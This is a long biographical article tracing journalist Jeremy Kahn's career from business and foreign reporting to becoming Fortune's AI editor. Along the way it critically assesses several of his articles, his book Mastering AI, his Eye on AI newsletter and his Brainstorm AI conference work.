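# Jeremy Kahn: from Bloomberg technology reporter to Fortune's AI editor

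## Who is Jeremy Kahn, and what did he do before he covered AI?

Jeremy Kahn is an American journalist and the artificial intelligence (AI) editor of Fortune, a U.S. business magazine. He is the lead author of Eye on AI, Fortune's newsletter on AI and business, and he wrote the book *Mastering AI* (2024). Before he joined the financial news company Bloomberg in 2011, he had worked as a journalist for about fourteen years, covering corporate accounting, crime, civil war and South Asian politics. None of his jobs in that time focused on AI.

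Most of the dates for those years come from short career notices that repeat one another. The fullest is *Kahn exits Bloomberg News for Fortune* (Graham, 2019), published on Talking Biz News, a site that tracks business journalists' job changes. *Kahn named AI editor at Fortune* (Roush, 2024), which announced his present post on the same site, repeats Graham's paragraph on his early career almost word for word, so the two count as one source. Kahn's own articles are better evidence, and several survive in full.

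### Fortune in New York, 1997–2004

Kahn earned a degree in history at the University of Pennsylvania and a master's in international relations at the London School of Economics, then went into business journalism. According to Fortune's page on him, *Jeremy Kahn*, he began his career at the magazine's New York office in 1997 and left in 2004. Graham gives the same years and calls him a staff writer. Roush, in *Tech reporter Kahn leaves Bloomberg News*, writes that he spent only six years there. Both accounts would fit if Kahn joined late in 1997 and left early in 2004.

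On 20 March 2000 Fortune published Kahn's *Presto Chango! Sales are Huge!*, about accounting at dot-coms, the internet companies whose share prices had soared in the late 1990s. His Fortune email address appeared at the end. The article was part of a group on the ethics of dot-coms. IRE, an association of investigative reporters, keeps the group in its library and describes another part of it, about chief executives who made millions by selling stock in their volatile companies.

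His subject was revenue, the money a company books from sales before subtracting costs. Many dot-coms had no profits, so investors valued them by their sales. If a company's shares traded at 200 times its expected sales, each extra dollar of reported revenue could in principle add $200 to its market value. VerticalNet, one of Kahn's examples, traded at 793 times. Executives with stock options therefore had a reason to report as much revenue as the rules allowed, and Kahn described how they did it.

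Priceline, which let customers name their own price for airline tickets and hotel rooms, reported $152 million in revenue for the third quarter of 1999, counting everything its customers had paid. It passed $134 million of that to the airlines, hotels and other suppliers and kept $18 million, the part that a travel agency would have called revenue. Its shares traded at about 23 times the $152 million and 214 times the $18 million. Priceline justified this by saying that it took on the risk of owning the tickets, which a travel agent does not, and that it could set its own margin. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. markets regulator, had so far accepted this. Kahn also found that the SEC had rejected much the same argument from a company that processed college applications online, because the colleges set the fees. The SEC would not name the company, and none of the seven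 such websites that Fortune contacted admitted to being the one.

Companies could also increase their reported revenue by swapping advertising space. Each could book its side of the swap as a sale, though no cash changed hands. StarMedia, a Latin American web portal, had announced quarterly revenue of $5.6 million, up 44% from the previous quarter; Kahn reported that 26% of it was barter. His table gave the share for seven more companies, from 25% at EDGAR Online to 7% at iVillage. Accounting rules required companies to record a swap at "fair value", but gave no method for calculating it when perhaps nobody had ever paid money for space on that web page.

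Coupons were a third way to inflate revenue. A shop that sold a $50 sweater for $40 could book the full $50 as revenue and count the $10 discount as a marketing expense. Kahn found an example in an obscure passage of 1-800-flowers.com's filing for a share offering. Plow & Hearth, a company it had bought, used to subtract promotional discounts from its revenue, but 1-800-flowers.com had moved $280,000 of those discounts into expenses. Amazon and others also counted warehousing and shipping as marketing, which made their profit margins look better and could lead investors to mistake a permanent cost for a temporary one.

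Kahn wrote that most of these practices were legal. He also cited Robert Willens, an accounting expert at the bank Lehman Brothers, who blamed short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) for the industry's bad name. The article stands up well against that complaint because much of it consists of figures that the companies themselves had disclosed and that a patient reader could check. Kahn predicted that regulators might curb some of the tricks but would "never be able to keep pace with the creativity of accounting wizards."

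Kahn also worked outside business journalism in those years. In the autumn of 2003 he filed *Dispatches From Ivory Coast* (2003) as a fellow of the International Reporting Project, a programme at Johns Hopkins University. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, later described the programme's purpose as filling the gaps that budget cuts had left in foreign reporting. Kahn's biographies mention Ivory Coast but not the fellowship, and they don't explain how he combined it with his job at Fortune, which, by their dates, he still held.

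The dispatch comes from Man, a city in the west of the country that rebels had held through the worst of the civil war. It opens in a nightclub full of off-duty rebel soldiers. Kahn's host, a 28-year-old who went by "L'Étudiant" (the student), ran communications for the rebels' western command. A former student politician, he lost a struggle for control of the national student federation in early 2000 to a supporter of President Laurent Gbagbo's party. He went into hiding as death squads hunted opposition figures in Abidjan, and then joined the rebellion. Kahn had already met the winner of that struggle, whose rhetoric he called hateful. He plainly liked L'Étudiant better, but he still told readers that the young men in the club lived by extorting taxes and road tolls, and he asked what work they could go back to in a country where most graduates had found none before the war. The dispatch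 is a first-person sketch of one town and relies heavily on L'Étudiant's account of himself. Kahn writes about how people make their money, as he did in the Priceline piece, but the two articles otherwise have little in common.

### The New Republic and a murder in Baltimore, 2004–2007

Kahn left Fortune in 2004 to become managing editor of The New Republic, a U.S. political magazine, and, according to Graham, stayed until 2006. This was his only job before Bloomberg in which he mainly edited. A managing editor runs a publication's daily production, usually one rank below the editor-in-chief, and works mostly on other people's articles, so the job brings few bylines. However, Simon & Schuster's *Jeremy Kahn*, his publisher's note on him, lists The New Republic among the magazines he has written for.

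The record then has a gap of some months. Graham's account goes directly from The New Republic to New Delhi, but Fortune dates Kahn's years in New Delhi from 2007. Kahn may have spent the missing months freelancing in Washington, since Roush describes him as having been a freelance writer "in India and Washington". That would also fit the subject of "The Story of a Snitch", his article for the U.S. politics and culture magazine The Atlantic about the killing of a witness in nearby Baltimore.

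The witness was John Dowery, who had agreed to testify in federal court against a drug gang. Gunmen had already shot him outside his home, but he survived and kept cooperating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Two indicted in witness' killing* (2007), he came back to Baltimore for Thanksgiving in 2006, and the gang killed him in a local bar. Kahn's article describes that second shooting, so Kahn must have finished it in the last weeks of 2006 or later, in or close to the gap.

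*It's Hard Out There for a Snitch*, a blog post from the libertarian magazine Reason, recommends the piece and quotes it at length. Kahn used Dowery's death to explain why so few people in some city neighbourhoods will talk to the police. "Snitch" once meant a jailhouse informant or a criminal who testified against partners. By the time Kahn wrote, people were applying it to ordinary witnesses, and "Stop snitching" had become a slogan on T-shirts and in hip-hop lyrics. He traced the silence to a long loss of trust in government that began in the civil-rights era, when the authorities used informants against groups such as the Black Panthers, and sped up with the war on drugs. David Kennedy, a criminologist at John Jay College in New York, told him that the silence resulted from "20 years of profligate drug enforcement". Kahn wrote that where half the young black men in a neighbourhood are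 in jail, on bail or on parole, residents come to see the police as the enemy.

One man's death cannot establish an argument that broad, but it does illustrate the fear. Two men shot Dowery in the head in a crowded bar, and nobody came forward to say they had seen it. Kahn's account ended with no suspects and no witnesses. Federal prosecutors later charged two men with the murder in an indictment unsealed in November 2007, the Examiner reported.

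The piece was reprinted in *The Best American Crime Reporting 2008*. *More of the Best* (2009), a guide to the series by a member of the website MetaFilter, lists Kahn as the piece's author. Westword's *Thieves, snitches and killers* (2008) describes the anthology as a collection from the country's leading magazines and weeklies, guest-edited by the novelist Jonathan Kellerman, with contributors including Calvin Trillin and Malcolm Gladwell.

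### New Delhi, 2007–2011

In India, Kahn wrote for many outlets at once. Graham lists eight from those years, including Newsweek, The New York Times, Smithsonian, The Boston Globe and his first employer, Fortune. Two articles show the range of his work; one is a news report, and the other is closer to an argument.

In late November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai, held two luxury hotels and a Jewish centre for three days, and killed more than 170 people. On 9 December The New York Times ran Kahn's report from the city on the technology the gunmen had used. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2008), a digest of articles on security threats, reprinted it the same day. The attackers had crossed the Arabian Sea from Karachi with a satellite navigation handset and had studied their targets on Google Earth. During the siege their handlers, apparently watching live television,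 told them by phone where the security forces were moving.

The story focused on those calls because the handlers used internet telephony, which carries conversations as data. Kahn explained why that slowed the police. A conventional trace leads only to the switching station where the call turns into internet data, which may be thousands of miles from the caller. The phone number doesn't show where the caller is either, since a New York number can ring in Thailand. Investigators have to ask the service provider for the caller's internet address, then work out where the device using it was, and such addresses change often. This can take days longer than an ordinary trace, and longer still if the provider is abroad.

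Kahn also quoted experts who suspected that security services complained too much. They told him that internet calls leave a far richer trail of data than calls from an old pay phone. Matt Blaze, a computer security specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that fifteen years earlier the attackers probably could not have phoned their handlers during the attack, so investigators would have had no calls to trace. This article is the closest of Kahn's early work to the technology reporting he took up later.

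Kahn's *Why India Fears China* appeared in Newsweek, a U.S. news magazine. RealClearWorld, a site that collects foreign-affairs articles, ran an excerpt dated 12 October 2009. Indian television had spent the late summer reporting that Chinese troops were crossing the disputed Himalayan border. India's military had counted a record 270 border violations in 2008, nearly double the year before. Bharat Verma, the editor of a defence journal, predicted that China would attack before 2012.

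Kahn argued that such warnings "completely misread China's intent". He pointed to Tibet, which had ceded the district of Tawang to British India in 1914. If Beijing accepted the border drawn then, it would be admitting that Tibet had once been free to give away land, and therefore independent. After the unrest in Tibet in 2008, China could not risk that admission and pressed its border claims harder. Kahn therefore saw the troop movements as a matter of control at home. M. Taylor Fravel, a specialist on the dispute at MIT, supported him, noting that many of the soldiers in Tibet belonged to internal-security units without heavy armour or artillery. Kahn wanted India to buy longer-range weapons, open the border to trade, and find a polite reason for the Dalai Lama to put off a visit to Tawang.

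Verma's deadline passed without a war, which supports Kahn's reading. But Kahn offered less evidence for his view that there was "little reason to doubt" China's stated aim of a peaceful rise than for his account of the border. Readers at RealClearWorld raised other objections. One cited the journalist Neville Maxwell's argument that India had provoked the war of 1962, which Kahn had described as a Chinese invasion. Another noted that Indian officials had denied several of the reported incursions, including the helicopter flight that Kahn described at the start of his article.

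Kahn's biographies list travel to more countries than these articles cover. World Media Group's *Jeremy Kahn*, a profile from an association of publishers, adds Sri Lanka and Nepal, which fit his years in New Delhi, and Iraq and Venezuela, for which it gives no dates. SXSW London's *Jeremy Kahn*, a festival speaker profile, also lists Iraq and Venezuela, with no year or article for either. Kahn's time in New Delhi ended in 2011, and he moved to Bloomberg.

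## How did he come to cover AI at Bloomberg?

Kahn worked at Bloomberg from 2011 to June 2019. He first wrote about finance and economics for its magazine, Bloomberg Markets, and then, from about 2016, reported on technology for Bloomberg News. He says in his book and in a later interview that he began covering AI in 2016, but he doesn't say in either why he took up the subject.

### Finance, then technology

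Talking Biz News published two notices when Kahn left Bloomberg. Graham lists technology reporting as his most recent job there and Bloomberg Markets as the one before it. Roush (2019), in *Fortune hires deputy editor, three other new staffers*, adds that Kahn had spent "the past three years" reporting on technology. If that figure is exact, he changed jobs in mid-2016, after about five years at the magazine. Neither notice names an article from those five years. Finance was at least familiar to Kahn, who had once critically examined Priceline's accounts.

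By the time he left Bloomberg, Kahn was a senior technology reporter in London, covering the city's tech companies, according to Roush. None of the notices gives the date he moved there, so he may already have been in London while he wrote for the magazine.

AI was only part of Kahn's job as a technology reporter. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, lists ten of his stories under *Articles by Jeremy Kahn*. Their subjects include a Lithuanian banking licence for the payments company Revolut, a $40 million investment in the cyber-security firm Tessian, and a security company's finding that hackers could turn popular robots into bugging devices or weapons. Three of the ten are about self-driving vehicles. One of these is about enthusiasts who had begun to argue, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, that pedestrians should change how they cross the street. Another story on the list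 describes how researchers in Florence used AI software to read the largest technology companies' privacy policies and found that some might be breaking the European Union's new data law. An insurance publication picks stories useful to its readers, so the list is a poor guide to how Kahn divided his time, but it shows how often AI came up in stories about something else.

### AlphaGo and narrow AI

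In about mid-2025, Kahn said on The Minor Consult, a podcast hosted by Lloyd Minor, dean of Stanford's medical school, that he "really started covering" AI in 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI lab DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In the introduction to *Mastering AI* (2024), Kahn calls the match "a seminal achievement in computer science", but he doesn't say that it drew him to the subject. He may have come to AI through his beat, since he seems to have started covering technology that same year, and DeepMind, which had just become famous, has its headquarters in London.

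Go had been hard for computers because it has far too many possible sequences of moves for a program to check them all. AlphaGo instead used probabilities, learned from earlier games, to judge which moves were worth considering. Kahn overstates the contrast with chess when he writes that chess software can analyse every combination by brute calculation, since no computer can work through every possible game of chess either. Older chess programs searched many moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with rules that people had largely written. Nobody had managed to write good enough rules for scoring Go positions, so AlphaGo had to learn how to score them.

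Kahn also covered later game-playing systems. DeepMind built one that beat top players at StarCraft II, a video game of war and resource-gathering, and OpenAI, then a small research group in San Francisco, built a team of AI players for the fast-moving game Dota 2. He thought StarCraft was a little closer to real life than Go, where both players can see the whole board. But nobody could use the software that mastered these games directly for anything else.

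All of these systems were narrow AI, meaning software that does one task. The commercial products of the time, which recommended films or tagged people in photos on social media, were also narrow AI, but most people who used them didn't think of them as AI. Kahn recalls that his editors "would sometimes shrug" when he suggested a story on such an advance. In retrospect he doesn't blame them, because the software was so unlike the AI everyone knew from films. He also quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's quip that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", meaning that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a program has it. Kahn wrote this account after ChatGPT had made AI famous, and he doesn't name the editors or the stories they passed over.

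### "Artificial Intelligence Has Some Explaining to Do"

His editors did take *Artificial Intelligence Has Some Explaining to Do*, which Bloomberg Businessweek published in December 2018. The magazine's Middle East edition ran it under Kahn's name on 1 January 2019. The story is about explainability, or how far people can find out why an AI system reached a given result.

Kahn began by explaining why the problem exists. A programmer chooses the data and writes the algorithm, which tells the software how to learn from that data, but doesn't decide what it will learn. As a result, the software can find connections too complicated for a person to spot, but even its builders often can't tell why it reached a particular conclusion.

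He then treated this as a sales problem. Hospitals, banks and police forces won't spend much on software they don't trust, because a bad recommendation harms them far more than a bad film suggestion harms a Netflix subscriber. By law, American insurers also had to be able to explain why they had refused someone cover or charged them more than a neighbour. In Europe, Kahn said, the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, gave people a "right to a human review" of any algorithmic decision affecting them. The actual rule covers only decisions that software makes entirely by itself and that have legal or similarly serious effects. His example of a bank that turns down a loan is covered if no employee took part in the decision.

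The figures in the article came from IBM, which had surveyed 5,000 businesses about using AI. Of these, 82 percent wanted to use it, but two-thirds of that group, about 2,700 businesses and more than half the sample, were reluctant to go ahead. Lack of explainability ranked as the biggest obstacle. The share of executives who worried that AI's workings were too opaque had risen to 60 percent, from 29 percent in 2016.

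IBM had an interest in those numbers. Kahn's source for the survey was David Kenny, who until that month had been IBM's senior vice president for cognitive services. Kahn also reported that IBM's stand at a big AI research conference in Montreal that December had advertised the "explainability" of its software. He didn't connect the two, and he didn't say how IBM had chosen the businesses or worded its questions. The survey is reasonable evidence that customers were uneasy, but weak evidence of how many would have bought AI if someone had explained it to them.

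IBM's product listed the three to five factors that had most influenced a decision. It also recorded where the data had come from, and helped customers remove information that could lead to discrimination, such as race and stand-ins for it like postal codes. Google, Accenture, Deloitte and KPMG were offering competing tools to explain algorithms or check them for bias, and a Californian start-up called Kyndi had trademarked the phrase "Explainable AI".

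Mikhail Parakhin, the chief technology officer of the Russian internet company Yandex, gave Kahn two objections to all this. The first was that models simple enough for a person to follow completely are generally less accurate. "There is no way to cheat around that," he said. He also thought that many of the explanations being sold were misleading. A complicated decision may depend on a great many small influences, and a list of the top few leaves most of them out, so the customer comes away with "fake psychological peace of mind". This second objection is more damaging to a product like IBM's. A bank that might be careful with software it knows it can't see inside may stop checking once it has a neat list of five factors.

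Kahn contrasted this with a system that DeepMind had built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. DeepMind worried that doctors wouldn't trust a diagnosis they couldn't follow, so it divided the work between two algorithms. One marked the areas of an eye scan that seemed to show disease, and the other used those markings to reach a diagnosis. A doctor could check whether the markings were right.

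The example shows that an accurate system need not be completely opaque, but it doesn't refute Parakhin. Kahn gave no accuracy figure for a single algorithm working on the same scans, so his readers couldn't tell whether splitting the work between two algorithms had reduced accuracy. He also overstated what doctors could see when he wrote that they could see "exactly what in the eye scan had led to the diagnosis". They could see what the first algorithm had marked, but not how the second had weighed it. Neil Rabinowitz, a DeepMind researcher, told him that the approach works where people already know roughly what reasoning should lead to the answer and can train the software on it, but people often don't know that reasoning.

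Kahn ended with a point that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, had made on Twitter. No model can be interpretable for everyone, because an engineer fixing a fault in the software and an executive relying on its advice need different explanations. This is a problem for any company selling explainability as a single feature. Kahn had asked what dot-com companies were counting as revenue in his 2000 piece, and here he similarly asked what companies meant by explainability, another word they were using to sell themselves.

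### DeepMind's eye scans as a business story

Kahn had already reported on the eye system that summer. *Google's DeepMind AI Not Only Identifies Eye Diseases But Goes Step Further*, a digest of health coverage in KFF Health News' Morning Briefing, credits him with Bloomberg's story of 13 August 2018, which focused on DeepMind's plans for its research. The company planned clinical trials for 2019. If they succeeded, it would seek approval for a product that Moorfields could introduce across the UK, free for the first five years. None of DeepMind's machine-learning algorithms had yet become part of a healthcare product.

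The research went back to 2016. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates*, the partners trained the software on thousands of old, anonymised scans. DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018) reports that the system could recommend how to refer patients with more than 50 eye diseases as accurately as leading doctors, and describes the results as early. Kahn's December article instead describes the software as diagnosing 50 diseases as well as human experts. The slip is small, but naming a disease is a different task from deciding how to refer a patient, and the difference would matter in a hospital.

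### Large language models, 2018–2019

Kahn says the beat began to change in 2018, when researchers made rapid progress with large language models, AI systems trained to predict which words are likely to fill a gap in a sentence or come next. Training adjusts the model whenever its prediction is wrong. Researchers found that a big enough model trained only in this way could also translate, summarise and answer questions, jobs that had each needed a separate system before. The models of 2018 usually still needed some extra training for each job, but that training no longer had to start from scratch.

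This changed the kind of story Kahn could write as a business reporter. The eye system was news for hospitals, but a model that handled language in general was potentially news for any company with documents to read or customers to answer, because one expensive piece of software could serve many purposes. Kahn recalls writing about the "potentially far-reaching impact on business" for Bloomberg and then for Fortune. But the technology was still hidden inside existing products, which he thinks kept most people, including many experts, from seeing how much was about to change.

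Two of Kahn's stories from February 2019, published a few days apart, show an older and a newer kind of AI. On February 12, Fortune carried a Bloomberg report by Olivia Carville and Kahn on "Miss Debater", an IBM system that had just lost a debate to a human. The headline described the system as strong on facts and short on emotion. It was six years old, and IBM had built it specifically to debate.

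Kahn's *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (2019) appeared four days later. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in the style of a short sample, though Kahn didn't use its name. He opened with the false news stories that Russia had spread during the 2016 U.S. election, which people had to write themselves. He then reprinted an example from OpenAI. A person had written two sentences about the theft of a train carriage carrying nuclear materials in Cincinnati, and the software had written the rest of the report, including references to government agencies and quotations from officials.

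The result reads smoothly but contains errors a careful reader could catch. It quotes a U.S. energy secretary called Tom Hicks, when the real one was Rick Perry, and it puts Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati. One official promises to "secure the theft". Kahn pointed out none of these errors, quoted no outside expert, and showed only one sample, which OpenAI had picked. He reported that the company was withholding its most powerful versions, the source code and the training data for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November. The article is much thinner than the one on explainability and covers disinformation rather than business, so it only partly matches his memory of what he was writing at the time.

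Language models also changed the explainability problem, since a user can ask one to explain its answer. On The Minor Consult, more than six years after the Businessweek article, Kahn said these explanations had some value, because a doctor can reject a recommendation whose stated reasons make no sense. But he said researchers disagree about whether the stated reasons reflect how the model reached its answer, a concern close to Parakhin's old complaint about false comfort. He was more hopeful about research that looks inside the software. By analysing systems that play chess, he said, experts had learned that the programs gave more weight to controlling the middle of the board than to the value of the pieces they might lose. He hoped similar methods would work on language models, but did not think they were ready for commercial use.

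Kahn's last day at Bloomberg was 17 June 2019. He was returning to Fortune to cover AI and other disruptive technology, still in London. Graham quotes him as "eager to play a role in rejuvenating a fantastic magazine and brand".

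## What has he done at Fortune since 2019?

When Kahn returned to Fortune, he at first wrote articles and shared a weekly newsletter. He became the magazine's AI editor in early 2024. He still reports, and he now also leads a small team, co-chairs conferences and co-hosts a video podcast.

### Newsletter writer and general business reporter

Eye on AI came out weekly when Kahn began writing it. He wrote the issue of 12 November 2019, *A.I. Is Everywhere—But Where Is Human Judgment?*, after a week at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He reported that many companies had finished testing machine learning, software that learns from data, and were using it across their businesses.

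Kahn shared the *Eye on AI* newsletter with Jonathan Vanian, another Fortune writer. Its archive lists 15 issues between 10 August and 10 November 2021. Vanian wrote eight, Kahn wrote six, and they wrote one together, on the technologist Kai-Fu Lee's ideas about what AI would make possible by 2041.

In early 2020, Kahn still covered more than AI. Fortune lists 15 articles under his name between 26 March and 27 April, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and only two are newsletter issues. He wrote about hospitals running short of oxygen, European companies paying their bills late, the strain on the European Union, and a hedge fund manager who was up 27% in a market that was down 30%. Two of the articles, both written with Katherine Dunn, were about Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, who had caught the virus. Both newsletter issues were also about the pandemic, and in one he suggested that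 "boring A.I." might turn out to be the real lifesaver.

### The race for human-level AI

In January 2020 Fortune published a package of magazine coverage on AI. Kahn previewed it for his newsletter readers in *The ultimate guide to the state of today's A.I.* (2020). His own contribution was *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (2020). In *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?* (2021), he called that article a cover story.

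In the article, Kahn asked why some of the world's most valuable companies were spending heavily on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single piece of software that could learn almost any task at least as well as a person. Only narrow AI existed at the time, and many computer scientists thought AGI was decades away at best. Kahn explained AGI's appeal with the example of a company choosing where to build a factory. A task force of 15 people might need weeks or months to decide. An AGI would weigh suppliers, transport, land prices, wages and taxes in minutes, explain its recommendation, and issue the work orders once managers agreed.

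Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and Kahn explained what it would get in return. It would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology developed on the way to AGI, though any AGI would belong to the non-profit part of OpenAI. Some of the money would also come back to Microsoft, because OpenAI had agreed to rent computing power only from it.

Neither company let its executives talk to Kahn about the deal, so he looked at what Google had gained from its own labs. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million. DeepMind said its software had helped cut the cooling bill at Google's data centres by 40%, and one of its algorithms produced the voice of Google's digital assistant. But DeepMind's administrative expenses, including staff and computing, were $746 million in 2018 alone. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Kahn that companies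 like these cared mostly about better narrow AI. Kahn concluded that even if Microsoft lost the race, the deal might be the best $1 billion investment its chief executive, Satya Nadella, ever made.

The article was much more critical of OpenAI than his Bloomberg story about GPT-2. OpenAI believed that an important way to reach AGI was to build ever larger neural networks, which are software loosely modelled on the brain. Kahn wrote that few researchers outside the company agreed. The psychologist Gary Marcus told him there was no evidence that bigger networks would suddenly acquire common sense. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked, "Have these guys never heard of the law of diminishing returns?" Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University accused OpenAI of "aggressive press manipulation" to raise money, which the company denied. This time Kahn also reported that some computer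 scientists thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 for publicity.

The sceptics' case against size soon looked weaker. In June 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a far larger language model trained on a supercomputer built by Microsoft. Kahn writes in his book that GPT-3 stunned computer scientists because no earlier software had written so well. His view of the deal has therefore held up better than his sources' view of the technology. He made one technical slip, writing that the algorithm behind each of OpenAI's Dota 2 players "took in" 159 million parameters, as if these were data rather than the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.

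### Misjudging ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kahn looked at it that day and expected "yet another shuffle forward". He had already written about InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had launched almost a year before. It was easier to control with written instructions than GPT-3 and less likely to produce racist or otherwise toxic text, and it could translate, summarise and write code. The public had barely noticed InstructGPT. ChatGPT seemed to do much the same things, so Kahn saw no reason why people would react differently.

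He still says that the two systems were similar, but he misjudged how people would react. He writes in his book that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within a month. The usual estimate is two months, which is still far faster than the roughly four and a half years he gives for Facebook. Kahn writes that he was "surprised by the surprise" and shouldn't have been, because the form a technology takes affects how people respond to it. He compares ChatGPT's simple chat window to Google's search bar, and points out that the Ford Model T was more than an engine and a set of wheels.

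He returned to the subject in *Fortune AI Editor Jeremy Kahn on How AI Is Rewiring Our Lives*, the 16 September 2025 episode of the podcast The Minor Consult. He said ChatGPT was the first simple way for most people to use a large language model, and they could talk to it about anything. They hadn't known that AI could hold a conversation, whereas he had been watching it improve "day in, day out". This time he compared ChatGPT with tools that OpenAI had released for developers the previous summer, and didn't name InstructGPT. Both accounts are recollections, and the difference doesn't change his explanation that he had judged ChatGPT by what was new to someone who already followed AI.

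### AI editor

Roush reported on 2 January 2024, thirteen months after ChatGPT came out, that Kahn had moved from senior writer to AI editor. Kahn was to build a small team to expand Fortune's AI coverage, co-chair three Brainstorm AI conferences that year, and oversee Eye on AI as it went to two issues a week.

Kahn both edits and reports at Fortune, whereas at The New Republic he mainly edited. According to a speaker profile from MWC Barcelona, a mobile-technology trade show, he leads a small team covering AI globally, writes and edits the newsletter, and writes for both the magazine and the website.

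His colleagues now write much of Eye on AI, though Fortune calls him the newsletter's lead author. Fortune lists 13 issues from 21 May to 2 July 2026, one every Tuesday and Thursday. Kahn wrote the main article in six of them, Beatrice Nolan in six and Sharon Goldman in one.

### What is in an issue of Eye on AI?

The 9 July 2024 issue, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, shows how Kahn and a colleague divided the work. It opens with an essay by Kahn announcing that his book was published that day. He summarised the book and linked to an excerpt in Fortune and a page where readers could buy it.

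He then advertised Brainstorm AI Singapore, inviting readers to join him there on 30 and 31 July and naming some of the speakers. He also offered newsletter subscribers half off the registration fee with a code that included his first name and last initial.

A note then credited Goldman with curating and writing most of what followed. The three news items covered the Republican party's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, a meeting of religious leaders in Hiroshima to sign a statement on AI ethics, and the actor Nicolas Cage's fear that studios would use AI to copy his likeness. The research section covered a Princeton paper on AI agents, systems that take actions such as booking a flight. The paper warned that the usual tests might reward agents that do well on them but badly in practice.

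The issue then linked to four Fortune articles, including Kahn's on a video-making start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and gave a calendar of four events, two of them Fortune's own. It ended with "Brain Food", a short commentary, this time on small language models, which cost much less to train than large ones. Kahn's essay gave the issue its headline, but Goldman supplied most of the news. A footer described Eye on AI as "biweekly", meaning twice a week.

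### The publication of *Mastering AI*

Simon & Schuster published *Mastering AI* in the United States on 9 July 2024. A review in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly called it Kahn's "shrewd first book". The 336-page book explains AI's likely effects on work, education, the arts, politics and war to general readers. Its copyright page acknowledges Fortune material from 2020 to 2024, so at least some of the book comes from his work for the magazine.

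Kahn also interviewed people specially for the book, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders; Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of DeepMind; and Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. He also talked to dozens of start-up founders, economists, philosophers, writers and artists, as well as executives at large companies.

Kahn's British publisher, Bedford Square, published his book in hardback on 1 August 2024 and in paperback on 27 March 2025. It promoted him as "widely connected in the AI world" and as the writer of two Fortune cover stories about OpenAI. The American paperback followed on 8 July 2025, a year after the hardback.

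### Brainstorm AI

Fortune has held Brainstorm AI, its conference on AI for business leaders, every year since 2021. Kahn, then still a senior writer, was a co-chair by 2022, according to Fortune's speaker list for that year. His fellow co-chair Rana el Kaliouby was an executive at the technology company Smart Eye.

Kahn is both a co-chair and a moderator. A co-chair is one of the event's hosts. Fortune (2025) announced that Kahn, Jason Del Rey and Allie Garfinkle would lead that December's conference with Andrew Nusca, the editorial director of the Brainstorm series. The 2024 programme set aside 45 minutes for participants to have coffee with the co-chairs. A moderator runs one session, questioning the guests and keeping the discussion on its subject.

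Fortune's main Brainstorm AI conference takes place in San Francisco. In 2024 Fortune also planned conferences in London in April and Singapore in July. Attendance is by invitation. Registration for the 2025 event, at the St. Regis hotel in San Francisco, cost $3,500. The consulting firm Accenture was the event's founding partner, and the other sponsors were the software companies Rubrik, Blackbaud and Workday and the Irish government's investment agency, IDA Ireland.

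Fortune's agenda for the San Francisco conference in December 2024 lists Kahn as moderator of "Fueling AI's Future", a breakfast session on how to meet AI's growing demand for electricity without harming the environment. His guests were Mary de Wysocki, chief sustainability officer of the network-equipment maker Cisco; Lee Davidson, chief data and analytics officer of the investment-research firm Morningstar; Joe Paluska, chief marketing officer of the fusion-power developer Commonwealth Fusion Systems; and Enrique Bosch, director of corporate innovation at the American energy company Avangrid. Iberdrola, the Spanish energy company that owned Avangrid, hosted the session and sponsored the conference. The agenda doesn't record what Kahn asked or how hard he pressed his guests.

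Kahn helps lead conferences where he goes on stage to interview executives from the industries he covers. Some speakers come from companies central to his beat. One Fortune speaker list includes Kahn and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Accenture.

The newsletter both promotes the events and reports on them. In October 2021, Vanian wrote an issue called "Why you should attend Brainstorm A.I.", followed a month later by one on the buzz at the conference. Kahn continued the promotion in 2024 with a discount code. Fortune's announcement of the 2026 conference includes no policy for journalists who cover companies and also interview their executives on stage. This overlap alone is not evidence that Kahn has favoured anyone in his coverage.

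Kahn's conference work now extends beyond AI events. Fortune (2026) named him, Garfinkle and Del Rey as co-chairs of that June's Brainstorm Tech, its older and broader technology conference. His 11 June issue of Eye on AI drew on what executives had said at the conference to discuss why companies struggle to get a return on their AI spending.

### Outside events

Less is known about his appearances at other organisations' events. SXSW London listed him as a speaker in 2025, but neither his profile there nor his MWC Barcelona profile names a session.

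The Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, profiled Kahn when he was a senior writer at Fortune. The profile quotes him as saying that people might once have feared that the printing press and broadcasting would "obliterate the truth", but that these technologies had given people more ways to express themselves. He seems to have been defending a newer technology against the same charge. The profile doesn't identify the technology, the motion or the date, so it is weak evidence of what he argued.

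### Fortune AI Weekly and his work in late 2026

In July 2026 Kahn and Nolan started Fortune AI Weekly, a video podcast about the week's AI news and its importance for business. The first episode, *Anthropic's Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026), came out on 7 July. It took its title and main subject from Kahn's newsletter of five days earlier, *Fable and Mythos are back* (2026), which was about the U.S. government lifting export controls on two Anthropic AI models. The hosts also discussed reported talks about government ownership of OpenAI, the competition for computing power, and new research on AI and jobs.

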